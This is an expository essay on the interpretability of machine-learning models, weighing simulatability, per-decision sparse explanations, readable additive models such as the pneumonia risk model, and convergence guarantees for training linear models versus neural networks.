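Someone can step through a calculation correctly and learn nothing from it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a thought experiment that Choi retells. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese, giving answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle concluded that the person understands no Chinese. Choi replies that the intelligence is in the rulebook, which could not be a finite list of answers, since there are infinitely many questions about arithmetic alone. But even if Choi is right, the person in the room still learns no Chinese. Someone who spent 24 years working through GPT-2 small would likewise end up with one token and little idea of why the model produced it.

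The time limit also excludes some programs that people understand well. Monte Carlo tree search, a common method in game-playing programs, plays out many possible continuations, records the results, and spends more effort on the moves that have done best so far. A programmer can learn this in an afternoon, but nobody could carry out enough of it by hand to play at the program's level. If a person could step through a program in reasonable time, that person with a pencil could do the task at least as well as the program. Computers might still discover a rule simple enough for people to use, which would make people better at the task too, but most powerful programs are not that simple.

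Some people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) distinguish two kinds of simulatability. **Decision simulatability** means that a person can step through the model's procedure and get the same output for any input. **Theory simulatability** means that a person could study the algorithm for a few hours, return all the material, and then carry out the algorithm with a pen and blank paper, however long that took. Monte Carlo tree search passes the second test because its rules are short. A neural network fails it because a person who had studied the weights for hours still couldn't run the network without them.

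The tests often give opposite results. Thompson's chess table is decision simulatable because anyone can look up a move, but it isn't theory simulatable because nobody could memorise its millions of entries. The program that searches every line of chess to the end is theory simulatable, but running it by hand would take far too long. The score with five inputs passes both tests, and GPT-2 small fails both.

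An obvious objection to theory simulatability is that any program can be run on paper, as Turing showed, so the definition excludes nothing. Requiring the person to start with a blank sheet is meant to address this, since they must remember the whole algorithm. But then tree search and a neural network can both be simulated, and they seem to differ only in the length of their descriptions. On this objection, the property that matters is compressibility.

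By Choi's figures, a table of all products of single digits takes about 700 bits, and adding about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting up digits gives a method that works for numbers of any length. A table of products up to 100 times 100 takes about 70,000 bits and doesn't cover larger numbers. Children learn the 800-bit method and use it on blank paper for the rest of their lives.

The usual measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. But an object can have a short program that nobody could find or run in a human lifetime, and such a program is useless to a reader. Kt complexity is a variant that includes running time. It is the smallest value of |*p*| + log *t* over all programs *p* that produce the object, where |*p*| is the program's length in bits and *t* is its running time. With logarithms to base 2,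 doubling the running time raises this value by one, the same as adding one bit to the program. Kt complexity is closer to what a reader needs, but it still leaves out the time needed to find the program.

A person could in principle rerun a neural network's training on paper, but they would need the random starting weights and all the training data as well as the training code. The shortness of the code therefore doesn't show that the network is compressible. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text, about 80 times the size of the small version's weights, which take up about half a gigabyte.

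Another objection is that a person could not operate a large decision tree on a blank sheet either, because they would not remember all the questions, yet many people regard decision trees as a model case of interpretability. To learn a full tree of depth 10 in three hours, a person would have to memorise a question every ten or eleven seconds. A full tree of depth 5 has only 31 questions and might be manageable. Defenders of the test can accept this and say that small trees are interpretable and large ones are not, which is close to Lipton's conclusion. But a tree that classified photographs accurately would be large, so for such tasks the test rules out trees along with neural networks.

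Accepting the objection also brings back a memory limit, which paper was supposed to remove. This limit is much looser, because it depends on long-term memory and hours of study and covers only the description of the procedure, not the intermediate results. An expert could also learn a larger tree if it followed principles they already knew.

The test that matters depends on why someone wants to understand the model. A nurse checking a patient's risk score needs to step through that one calculation. A researcher worried that an AI system is following a dangerous general strategy may care less about any single decision than about what kind of procedure the system runs.

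### Decisions that turn on a few facts

The step count measures the work needed to reproduce the model's output exactly. People affected by a decision usually want something simpler, such as knowing which of their circumstances led to it. A model with a thousand inputs might refuse a loan because of one of them.

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV, to count the facts behind each decision separately. Sparsity is normally a property of the whole model, and the paper cites Miller's 7±2 as a reason to want it. But an applicant doesn't care about inputs that played no part in their own case. One of the researchers, Cynthia Rudin, had earlier made the case for sparse models with other colleagues.

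The calculation needs a reference point, a set of typical values for the inputs that the model must classify the other way. SEV<sup>−</sup> is the smallest number of the applicant's values that must be replaced with reference values to reverse the decision. SEV<sup>+</sup> starts from the reference and counts how few of the applicant's values are enough to produce the applicant's decision. With *p* inputs there are 2<sup>*p*</sup> ways of mixing the two sets of values, and the researchers search them in order, starting with single changes.

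In one example, a model rates an applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The reference person has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Giving the reference person the larger loan is enough to make them high risk, so SEV<sup>+</sup> is 1. Reducing the applicant's loan is not enough to make them low risk. Their housing or education has to change as well, so SEV<sup>−</sup> is 2. The number of facts needed to explain the same decision can therefore depend on the direction of the comparison.

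The result is easy to see for a linear model because each input adds to the total separately. Suppose an applicant's total is 12 points over the limit for a loan, and their missed payments add 15 points compared with the reference. Replacing that value with the reference reverses the decision, whatever the other 999 inputs are.

Sun and colleagues tested four kinds of model on a German credit dataset. Three of them, including a small neural network, used up to all 20 inputs. On average, one or slightly more of the applicant's values were enough to produce a high-risk rating, and fewer than two had to change to reverse it. The researchers had not trained any of these models to have short explanations.

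They then added a penalty to the training objective for each case where no single value was enough to explain the decision. On a dataset about income, this produced linear models in which every weight was nonzero and the average SEV<sup>+</sup> was exactly 1. An ordinary sparse linear model, with about 88% of its weights at zero, averaged 1.95, so it needed more values per decision than the dense models. The penalty had a negligible effect on accuracy.

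On credit data from FICO, however, the average SEV<sup>−</sup> was about 4. In another test, on criminal records, the researchers ruled out explanations that relied on age or sex, since a defendant cannot change either at will. For about a third of the people predicted to reoffend, no combination of the remaining changes would have reversed the prediction. Retraining the model reduced this share to about 3%, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

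Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) found in a follow-up, *Improving Decision Sparsity*, that the choice of reference also matters. A distant reference makes it easier to reverse a decision with one change, but the change may be absurd. For example, a 21-year-old with three years of credit history might be told that 15 years would have been enough, which would mean having had credit since the age of six. One remedy is to group the people with the favourable outcome into clusters and compare each applicant with the nearest cluster. Reversing the decision for one applicant in the FICO data took three changes with a single average reference, two if the reference could shift slightly, and one with a decision tree.

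For trees, Sun and colleagues searched through a large set of equally accurate models and found some with an average value of 1.00. They first merge any neighbouring leaves that make the same prediction, so two leaves that share a final question must make different predictions. Anyone who lands in one of them can reverse the decision by changing the answer to that question, so even a tree with a million such leaves would score 1.

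A decision can therefore have a short explanation whatever the size of the model, but that explanation gives a much weaker understanding than simulatability does. Someone who learns that they were denied a loan because of missed payments knows one change that would have altered the output in their own case. They cannot predict the model's output for the next applicant, much less check the model for mistakes.

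A low SEV also doesn't reduce the work of verifying it by hand. To confirm that missed payments were decisive in the model with 1,000 inputs, a reader who trusts the stated total needs only a couple of sums, but one who doesn't has to work through all 1,000 inputs, which takes the full 100 minutes. A neural network generally has no such shortcut, so the reader would have to run the whole network again with one input changed. Finding the smallest explanation takes many runs, because with 20 inputs there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs to try.

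Stronger guarantees also tend to make explanations longer. SEV<sup>+</sup> shows that a few facts are enough for the decision when everything else is typical. An abductive explanation is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Having no credit history might be enough to decide a loan for an average applicant but not for one with large savings, so an abductive explanation would have to mention the savings too. According to *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), such explanations are often too large to be practical. A common compromise is to look for facts that make the decision likely instead of certain.

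Even then, the best short explanation may be very hard to find. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) look for the best weighted sum of at most *k* inputs to explain one decision. They prove that this problem is NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard for neural networks. Roughly, this means that a computer has to search a huge number of candidates, and that scoring even one can involve counting over a huge number of possible inputs. This is a worst-case result, and their method avoids the difficulty by minimising a related error that is easier to compute. But a person with pencil and paper could not repeat the search, so they would have to trust the software that did it.

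## The view that understanding each part is enough

Decomposability, the requirement that each part of a model make sense on its own, is appealing because a reader could study the parts once and apply that knowledge to every decision. Software that finds a short explanation, by contrast, has to search again for each new decision. The reader can also stop after ten parts and continue the next day, so the whole model never has to fit in working memory.

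### Models made of separate curves

Additive models are the best case for this view. They have the form

g(E[*y*]) = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*<sub>*p*</sub>)

where β<sub>0</sub> is a starting value, each f is the curve for one input, and g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the curves add up. For a risk of death, the total *s* is usually the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>). A total of 0 means a 50% risk, and a total of −2.2 means about 10%.

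If two patients differ only in age, the gap between their totals is the difference in height between their two points on the age curve, whatever their other inputs are. The change in probability, however, also depends on the other inputs. One extra point can raise a patient's probability from 12% to 27% or from 50% to 73%, so a reader who wants to know the change still has to add up all the curves.

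The plain form cannot represent interactions between inputs, such as a drug being dangerous only for older patients. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) noted in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* that this makes it significantly less accurate than more complex models, and proposed adding a few terms that each depend on two inputs. A reader can view each term as a heat map, a grid whose colours show the contribution of each combination of values.

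*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) works through one prediction from a model with two curves and one heat map. The readings are −0.36, 0.13 and 0.25. The paper gives their total as −0.02 and the probability as 49.5%, but they add up to +0.02, which makes the probability 50.5%. The paper made this mistake in adding only three numbers, although anyone with the readings written down can find it.

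### What the asthma curve revealed

The standard example of the benefits of reading parts comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.

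The project also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk below that of other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld that treatment from people who needed it.

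The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what other such patterns the networks contained. They used logistic regression instead, where they could change the sign of the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, trained an additive model on 9,847 of its patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had 46 inputs and ten pairwise terms, so 56 parts in all. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. Because the researchers had shifted every curve to average zero over the training patients, deleting one leaves the average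 total for those patients unchanged.

Reading the other parts revealed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found that the data contained no patients in that range. Hospitals had apparently treated those rates as normal and recorded them as zero, as they did for 91% of patients.

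A doctor needs only one of the 56 parts, and some medical knowledge, to see that the asthma term is dangerous. This is good but limited evidence for decomposability. Caruana and colleagues already knew about asthma from the rule system, so the lung-disease and chest-pain terms, which they left for further investigation, are a fairer test of what reading can discover. The doctor also cannot learn from the model how to redraw the asthma term, because the data include few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment. Deleting the term would not remove the whole problem either, because a patient with asthma and chronic lung disease would still get a lower score through the lung-disease term.

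### How long the parts take to read

On this view the size limit applies to each part separately. A curve can be easy to grasp even if it contains hundreds of values, because a reader only needs to see a few rises and falls. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, point out that a curve with more kinks (peaks and troughs) can be harder to take in. A term for two inputs needs a heat map, a term for three would need a stack of heat maps, and nobody could draw a readable plot of a term for ten. So decomposability limits how many inputs can interact within one part much more tightly than it limits the number of parts.

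The time needed to read the whole model grows with the number of parts. No standard figure exists for how long it takes to understand a part well enough to question it, so the table uses one minute and ten minutes per part, with a 40-hour working week.

| Model | Parts | At 1 minute each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with five inputs | 5 weights | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Additive model | 40 curves | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
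| Pneumonia model | 56 terms | 56 minutes | 9 hours 20 minutes |
| Additive model for hospital readmission | 4,456 terms | about 2 weeks | about 19 weeks |

The model with 40 curves has ten times as many parts as Cowan's estimate of working memory, but a person could read all the curves in a day at most, or split them with three colleagues and read ten each. A 41st curve would add between one and ten minutes, so the model doesn't stop being understandable at any particular number of curves. The curves need reading only once, whereas stepping through a prediction takes less than three minutes but has to be repeated for every patient, which would take about four and a half hours for 100 patients.

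Interactions between inputs quickly add to the reading time. Forty inputs make 780 pairs, and reading a heat map for every pair would take another 130 hours at ten minutes each. Lou and colleagues therefore keep only a few pairs.

The table omits GPT-2 small because time is not the main obstacle to understanding it. Its individual weights have no meaning that a reader could learn, even in ten minutes. Even when every part of a model is clear, we still have to ask whether understanding the parts amounts to understanding the whole. The same question arises for circuits in neural networks and for proofs too long for anyone to survey.

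Caruana and colleagues suggest similar limits. For models with fewer than about 50 terms, they would show experts the terms in the order the experts are used to. They would still show every term in a model with fewer than 100. The readmission model, which predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, has 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. They examined only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient, these included 19 hospital stays in the past year.

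They argue that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. Reading those terms may be enough to explain a prediction, but it would not have caught the asthma problem in advance. A harmful term among thousands could go unread until it affected someone. Even then, that patient's list might omit it, because the list shows the terms that raise the risk and a term like the asthma one lowers it.

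The alternative is to make the model smaller, which reduces its accuracy. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) wanted doctors to review a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. With all 714 inputs from an existing benchmark, the model's AUC was 0.872. The researchers cut it to 34 curves and 34 heat maps so that doctors could review it in a reasonable time, not because of any mental limit. The AUC fell to 0.850, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on picking out the patients who die, fell from 0.533 to 0.456.

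### When a part's meaning depends on the rest

Lipton raised two objections to decomposability, and Hegselmann and colleagues encountered both problems. His requirement that the inputs themselves be meaningful is harder to meet than it sounds. He observed that deep networks tend to work from raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. The 714 inputs in the intensive-care benchmark were six statistics for each of 17 measurements over each of seven time periods. Hegselmann and colleagues kept only the average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of each measurement over 48 hours. Even so, some inputs were meaningless, such as the standard deviation of height, since a patient's height does not change in two days.

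His other objection is that a weight can change sign when the model gains or loses inputs. He gives the example of vaccination and flu, to which I have added invented numbers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 older people and 200 of 1,000 younger people have had the vaccine. Among older people, 20% of the unvaccinated and 10% of the vaccinated catch flu. Among younger people, the figures are 4% and 2%. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, but 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are older. A model that includes age would give vaccination a negative weight, and a model without age would give it a positive one.

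Additive models have the same problem with whole curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, distinguish a harmless form from a serious one. In the harmless form, adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Caruana and colleagues prevented this by fixing each curve's average at zero. The serious form arises when some inputs nearly determine others, because part of an effect can then shift from one curve to another with almost no change in the predictions.

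Zhang and colleagues generated data in which the outcome depended directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, but input 5 was almost exactly the square of input 3. A model trained on inputs 1, 5 and 6 had an average error of 0.528, and one trained on inputs 1, 3 and 6 had an error of 0.539. Random noise in the outcome would alone produce an error of about 0.5. The models were about equally accurate, but a reader would conclude from the first that input 5 mattered and input 3 did not, and from the second the opposite.

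Defenders can reply that a curve describes the model, not the world. In the model without age, vaccinated people do get a higher predicted risk, so a reader who wants to know how the model behaves has learned something true. The sign also cannot change in a printed model, because it changes only if someone retrains the model on different inputs. Zhang and colleagues accept a version of this argument, saying that a model with one stable set of curves may be good enough for automating decisions, but not for learning about the data.

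This is a good reply if the reader only wants to predict what the model will do, but decomposability is also supposed to let the reader correct a part. A doctor who saw the positive weight on vaccination might well think it was a mistake and make it negative. In the model without age, this would make the predictions worse, because vaccinated people in that population do catch flu more often. The asthma term looks just as wrong, and there the doctor should change it, because the hospital would use the prediction to decide on treatment. The doctor can't distinguish these cases by looking at the parts alone, and needs to know what the model leaves out and what people will do with its output.

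Another reply is to treat related inputs as one part. Hegselmann and colleagues had to do this with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which is the sum of scores for eye opening, speech and movement. Their model had separate curves for the total and for its components, so a patient's eye-opening score affected the prediction through two curves. Reading the curves together solves the problem, but Hegselmann and colleagues concede that it contradicts the idea that each part can be read on its own. It also makes the parts larger. A group of four curves is probably manageable, but the groups could be much bigger in medical data, where many measurements are correlated.

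Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several models that fit about equally well. Comparing them shows which curves the data determine and which are arbitrary, but there is more to read. Ten versions of the 40-curve model would have 400 curves, which would take almost 67 hours to read at ten minutes each.

### People reading the parts

Hegselmann and colleagues also tested whether doctors could read the parts. Twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive-care department at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction and then worked through eight of the model's 68 parts. They answered a paper questionnaire and could use an interactive version of the graphs on a computer. They read values off the graphs correctly 91% of the time. They also judged 360 yes-or-no statements, such as whether risk rises once a patient takes more than 15 breaths a minute, and got 83%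 right, about the score expected from someone who knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. The doctors were typically "certain" that they had understood.

At that rate, a doctor who judged four such statements for each of 40 curves would get about 27 of the 160 wrong. Some of the errors may have come from curves that jumped up and down and heat maps with only faint patterns, which the doctors complained about. They found straight-line relationships easy. The error rate did not differ much between curves and heat maps, or between parts that fitted medical knowledge and parts that contradicted it.

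The doctors also had to say whether they would keep each part in the model. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.01, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement. They thought some doctors kept only graphs that matched their medical knowledge, while others kept most of them and planned to treat the output with caution. But choosing which parts to keep is the main practical reason for reading them, and the twelve doctors would have produced very different models from the same graphs. The 83% is a rough figure because the study was small and its statements were written for the study, but the questions are less likely to explain the disagreement.

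*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compared reading from memory with reading from the page. The researchers recruited people online to study models that predicted Boston house prices from 12 inputs, and 398 of the 1,858 who tried passed a chart-reading test. Each participant saw one of three models: a sparse linear model drawn as a bar chart of weights, a full additive model with a curve for every input, or COGAM, which mixed weights with a few smoother curves.

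Participants studied the charts, knowing they would be taken away, and then drew the relationships from memory. The full additive model took longest to read, and participants remembered it worst. They then got the charts back and answered questions about how much the price would change if one input went from one value to another. On these questions, participants with the full additive model were the most accurate, and those with the sparse linear model were the least accurate. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

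So the additive model, though the hardest to remember, gave the best results when readers had it in front of them. To answer a what-if question about an additive model, the reader needs only one curve and subtracts one height from another. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, though, because users of the sparse linear model had to multiply, and a calculator might have narrowed the gap. One participant who saw the mixed model complained that the weights "relied on me doing a large portion of the math".

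An earlier stage of the study seems to contradict the assumption that reading time grows in proportion to the number of parts. Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people on models with 4, 8 or 12 inputs and found that the logarithm of the reading time rose steadily with the number of segments between a curve's turning points. If the logarithms are natural, each typical curve multiplied the time by about 1.14, so a model with 40 curves would take about 40 times as long as one with 12. Under proportional growth, it would take just over three times as long. But these people were memorising, the fit explained only about a third of the variation, and 40 curves is far outside the range they saw. A reader who keeps the page has no obvious reason to spend longer on the fortieth curve than on the first.

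A more recent study, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), tested whether people read interactions better when a model splits them into simpler parts. It replaces heat maps with several curves for the same input, each applying under a stated condition. The 25 participants answered more questions correctly with these curves than with an additive model that used pairwise terms. However, everyone saw the conditional curves first and had practised on them, so the result is only suggestive.

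Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues came closest to comparing simulatability and decomposability directly in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). They generated 1,000 random formulas and asked people multiple-choice questions about them online. Some questions tested simulatability, for example by giving values for *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> and asking which of four numbers was closest to (5*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1)/cos(*x*<sub>2</sub> − 3.14). Others tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range while the others stay fixed, such as whether its value stays within bounds. The 334 respondents answered four questions of each kind and rated their confidence.

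The researchers then fitted a formula to predict the share of correct answers, weighted by confidence and expressed as a percentage:

79.1 − 0.2*a* − 0.5*b* − 3.4*c* − 4.5*d*

Here *a* counts all the variables, constants and operations, *b* counts the operations, *c* counts operations beyond the four of arithmetic (powers, roots, sines and cosines), and *d* counts how often one of those sits directly inside another. A weighted sum of five inputs has 19 components, nine of them operations, and scores about 71. The sine of the square root of *x* has only three components and scores about 66. The kind of operation therefore matters much more than the length of the formula, at least for short formulas. Extended to a weighted sum of 40 inputs, the equation gives a score of about 8, but that sum is far longer than any formula in the survey, and even among the surveyed formulas the equation explained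 only about half of the variation.

Virgolin and colleagues asked the two kinds of question separately but merged the answers before fitting, because they assumed that both measured interpretability equally well. The fitted formula therefore cannot show whether people still understand how one input behaves when a formula is too long for them to calculate. Their decomposability questions were also harder than reading a part, because the effect of one variable in a formula with nested operations can depend on everything around it, while in an additive model it depends on a single curve.

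## The view that understanding the training procedure is enough

All the demands discussed so far get harder to meet as a model grows, if only because a 41st curve takes a few more minutes to read. Algorithmic transparency is different because it concerns the procedure that fits the model to data. Someone who understands how a linear model with five inputs trains also understands how one with a million inputs trains.

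### Why linear models train predictably

Consider a model with one input and one weight, which predicts an outcome *y* as *wx*. Its average squared error on the training data is

*E*(*w*) = *aw*<sup>2</sup> − 2*bw* + *c*

where *a* is the average of *x*<sup>2</sup>, *b* the average of *xy* and *c* the average of *y*<sup>2</sup>. Plotted against *w*, this is a parabola that opens upwards, so it has exactly one lowest point, at *w* = *b*/*a*. The usual training method, gradient descent, starts at any weight and repeatedly moves downhill by the slope times a step size η. Each step multiplies the distance from the best weight by 1 − 2*a*η. If *a* is 1 and η is 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth at every step, and about 1% of it remains after 20 steps. If η is 1.1, the weight overshoots by more each time and never settles. Training therefore succeeds from any starting point if η is below 1/*a*,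 and anyone can calculate *a* in advance.

With more inputs, the parabola becomes a bowl. The bowl has a single lowest point only if no input is an exact weighted sum of the others. Suppose a dataset records a drug dose in two identical columns and the outcome equals the dose. Weights of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, but so do 0 and 1, or 3 and −2, so the bowl has a whole line of lowest points. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, notes that a linear regression with more inputs than training examples always has this problem, and that some input then has a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another. This is worse than Lipton's vaccination example, where the sign changes only if someone adds or removes inputs.

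One remedy is the lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to the size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. Tibshirani shows that if the inputs vary continuously, the lasso has a unique solution with probability one, however many inputs there are, but with discrete inputs it may not. On one small dataset with ten inputs, two lasso algorithms gave different answers, one with four nonzero weights and the other with three. Whether a reader thought the fourth input mattered would have depended on the software.

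Logistic regression also has a bowl-shaped error surface, but it needs a further condition: no weighted sum of the inputs may separate the two outcomes perfectly. If every patient over 80 died and every younger one survived, a larger weight on age would always reduce the error a little more, and the weight would grow forever. If the outcomes overlap and no input is redundant, there is one best set of weights. Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, recall that any step size below 2/*L* will reach it, where *L* is an upper limit on how sharply the surface curves. (In the example with one weight, *L* is 2*a*, which gives 1/*a* again.)

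With larger steps, training may never settle. Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, constructed datasets on which training cycles through the same few sets of weights forever, although it would settle if it started near the solution. The 2025 paper includes an example with 5,000 inputs in which the weights repeat every 13 steps.

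None of these conditions caps the number of inputs. A linear regression with a million inputs needs at least a million examples to have a unique solution, but adding a small penalty on the squared weights removes that requirement because it gives the loss a single minimum. The demands on a reader depend on the length and difficulty of the procedure and its proofs, which for linear regression fit on a page.

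### A large model with a guarantee and a small one without

A logistic regression with a million inputs can therefore be algorithmically transparent, even though a person would need about 70 days of nonstop work to calculate one prediction. A person could calculate a prediction of the dense network with 110 weights in 11 minutes, but training that network comes with no such guarantee.

Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, studied networks with one hidden layer, whose units each compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. They proved that finding the best weights is NP-hard even with two inputs, so probably no method can do it quickly for every dataset. The best exact algorithm they cite takes on the order of 2<sup>*k*</sup>*n*<sup>*dk*</sup> steps for *d* inputs, *k* hidden units and *n* examples. A network with 10 inputs,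 10 hidden units and one output has 110 weights, and with 100 examples this formula gives about 10<sup>203</sup> steps.

Finding the smallest adequate network is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimising the number of hidden units in a network with two hidden layers is NP-hard even with a single input.

These results concern exact solutions and the worst possible datasets, and engineers routinely train small networks successfully, but ordinary training can also get stuck. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) reports experiments where one network was trained to imitate another. When the learner had the same number of hidden units as its teacher, many runs stopped at one of a few distinct error levels above zero. With one extra unit, nearly all runs reached zero error. The larger network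 was therefore easier to train reliably, which is the opposite of what a cap on size would suggest.

Theory partly supports this. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that if a network with one hidden layer has at least as many parameters in that layer as there are training examples, its error surface has no valley that would trap training away from the best solution. However, *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in a type of network whose output weights must all be positive, one bad minimum persists however many units are added.

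Understanding a short training program is not enough to understand the trained model either, as GPT-2 small shows. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Practitioners understand this code and teach it to students, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they understood how a trained network tells a cat from a dog.

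| Model | Time to work through one prediction | What is known about its training |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a million inputs | about 70 days | It reaches the one best set of weights, under the conditions above |
| Dense network with 110 weights | 11 minutes | The steps are simple, but finding the best weights is NP-hard in general |
| GPT-2 small | 24 years for one token | The code is short, but no proof says where training will end |

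The table also separates two possible meanings of "understanding the training procedure". Knowing the procedure is enough for Lillicrap and Kording's purposes, and GPT-2 small meets that standard. Lipton wants to know in advance what the procedure will produce, a standard GPT-2 small does not meet.

### What theory can now say about networks

Theorists have learned a good deal about how networks train since Lipton wrote in 2016. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging that predicts broad quantities, such as the overall error, rather than individual weights.

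Some of it builds on the linear case. If a network is extremely wide and its starting weights are scaled in a certain way, each weight barely moves during training. The network's output then depends almost linearly on its weights, and with squared error the loss surface is again bowl-shaped. But such a network hardly changes its internal representation of the data, and Simon and colleagues regard it as a poor model of how real networks learn.

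The threshold from the parabola also appears in neural networks. When gradient descent uses all the training data at every step, the sharpest curvature of a typical network's error surface rises to about 2/η and stays there. Beyond that point, training would diverge in a simple bowl, but in a network the resulting oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists can predict the path of the weights quite accurately. Theory also shows how to scale the settings with a network's width, so engineers can tune the step size on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one.

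The error of large networks falls as a power law in data, computation and parameters, but no theory can reliably predict the exponent in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that people still train networks with methods found mostly by trial and error.

For transformers, the type of network GPT-2 belongs to, the proofs cover simplified versions. Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, analyse attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, with an unlimited number of attention units. Under some technical conditions, training with a single layer converges to the global optimum of an error measure that includes a penalty. With many layers, and GPT-2 small has twelve, they prove convergence only from a starting point already near a solution.

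*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) gets closer to what a reader might want, because it proves that training converges for a small transformer on one task and also identifies the algorithm the trained model carries out. The training examples came from ordinary gradient descent, but the model learned normalised gradient descent, a variant that adjusts the length of each step. Someone who knew only the training data and the code would probably have guessed the wrong algorithm. Finding the right one took a separate proof, even for a model far simpler than GPT-2 small.

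### What a guarantee is good for

The best argument for algorithmic transparency is that people often retrain models. A bank might refit its credit model every month on new customers, without an expert watching. Lipton suggests that a proof of convergence gives some confidence in such a model, because the proof holds for data nobody has seen yet. If the weights change sharply one month, the bank can look for the cause in the data, since the training cannot have got stuck. The proof guarantees that no other weights would fit the new data better, but not that the new model will be accurate.

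The guarantee also makes results reproducible. Two teams with the same data and settings will get the same weights, apart from rounding, whatever weights they start from. An auditor can also check the weights without repeating the training, because the slope at the bottom of a bowl is zero in every direction. For logistic regression without a penalty, this means that for any yes-or-no input, such as having missed a payment, the predicted probabilities for the customers who answer yes must add up to the number of them who defaulted. Every other input has a similar check, and weights that pass them all are the best possible.

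An auditor can therefore learn something useful about a model with a million inputs without reading its weights. In the pneumonia data, this rule means a logistic regression must predict as many deaths among the asthma patients as there really were. Anyone who knew this and how hospitals treated asthma could have foreseen that the model would underestimate the danger of sending those patients home.

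The argument for networks is that people who understand the training procedure can change the result. Lillicrap and Kording think that a trained network's weights are of little use beyond the task it already does, whereas its learning rule, architecture and objective help people build new systems. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel describes a case where this knowledge matters. Google researchers generated images to show the features an image classifier used to recognize dumbbells. The images included arms, probably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel notes that researchers usually fix such problems by retraining, perhaps with photographs of dumbbells on their own, because they can't easily tell which units to edit.

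### What the procedure leaves out

The obvious objection is that understanding the training procedure doesn't show what a particular model does with a particular input. The rule about totals holds for groups, so a customer refused a loan learns nothing from it about their own case. To explain the refusal, someone has to work through the million inputs.

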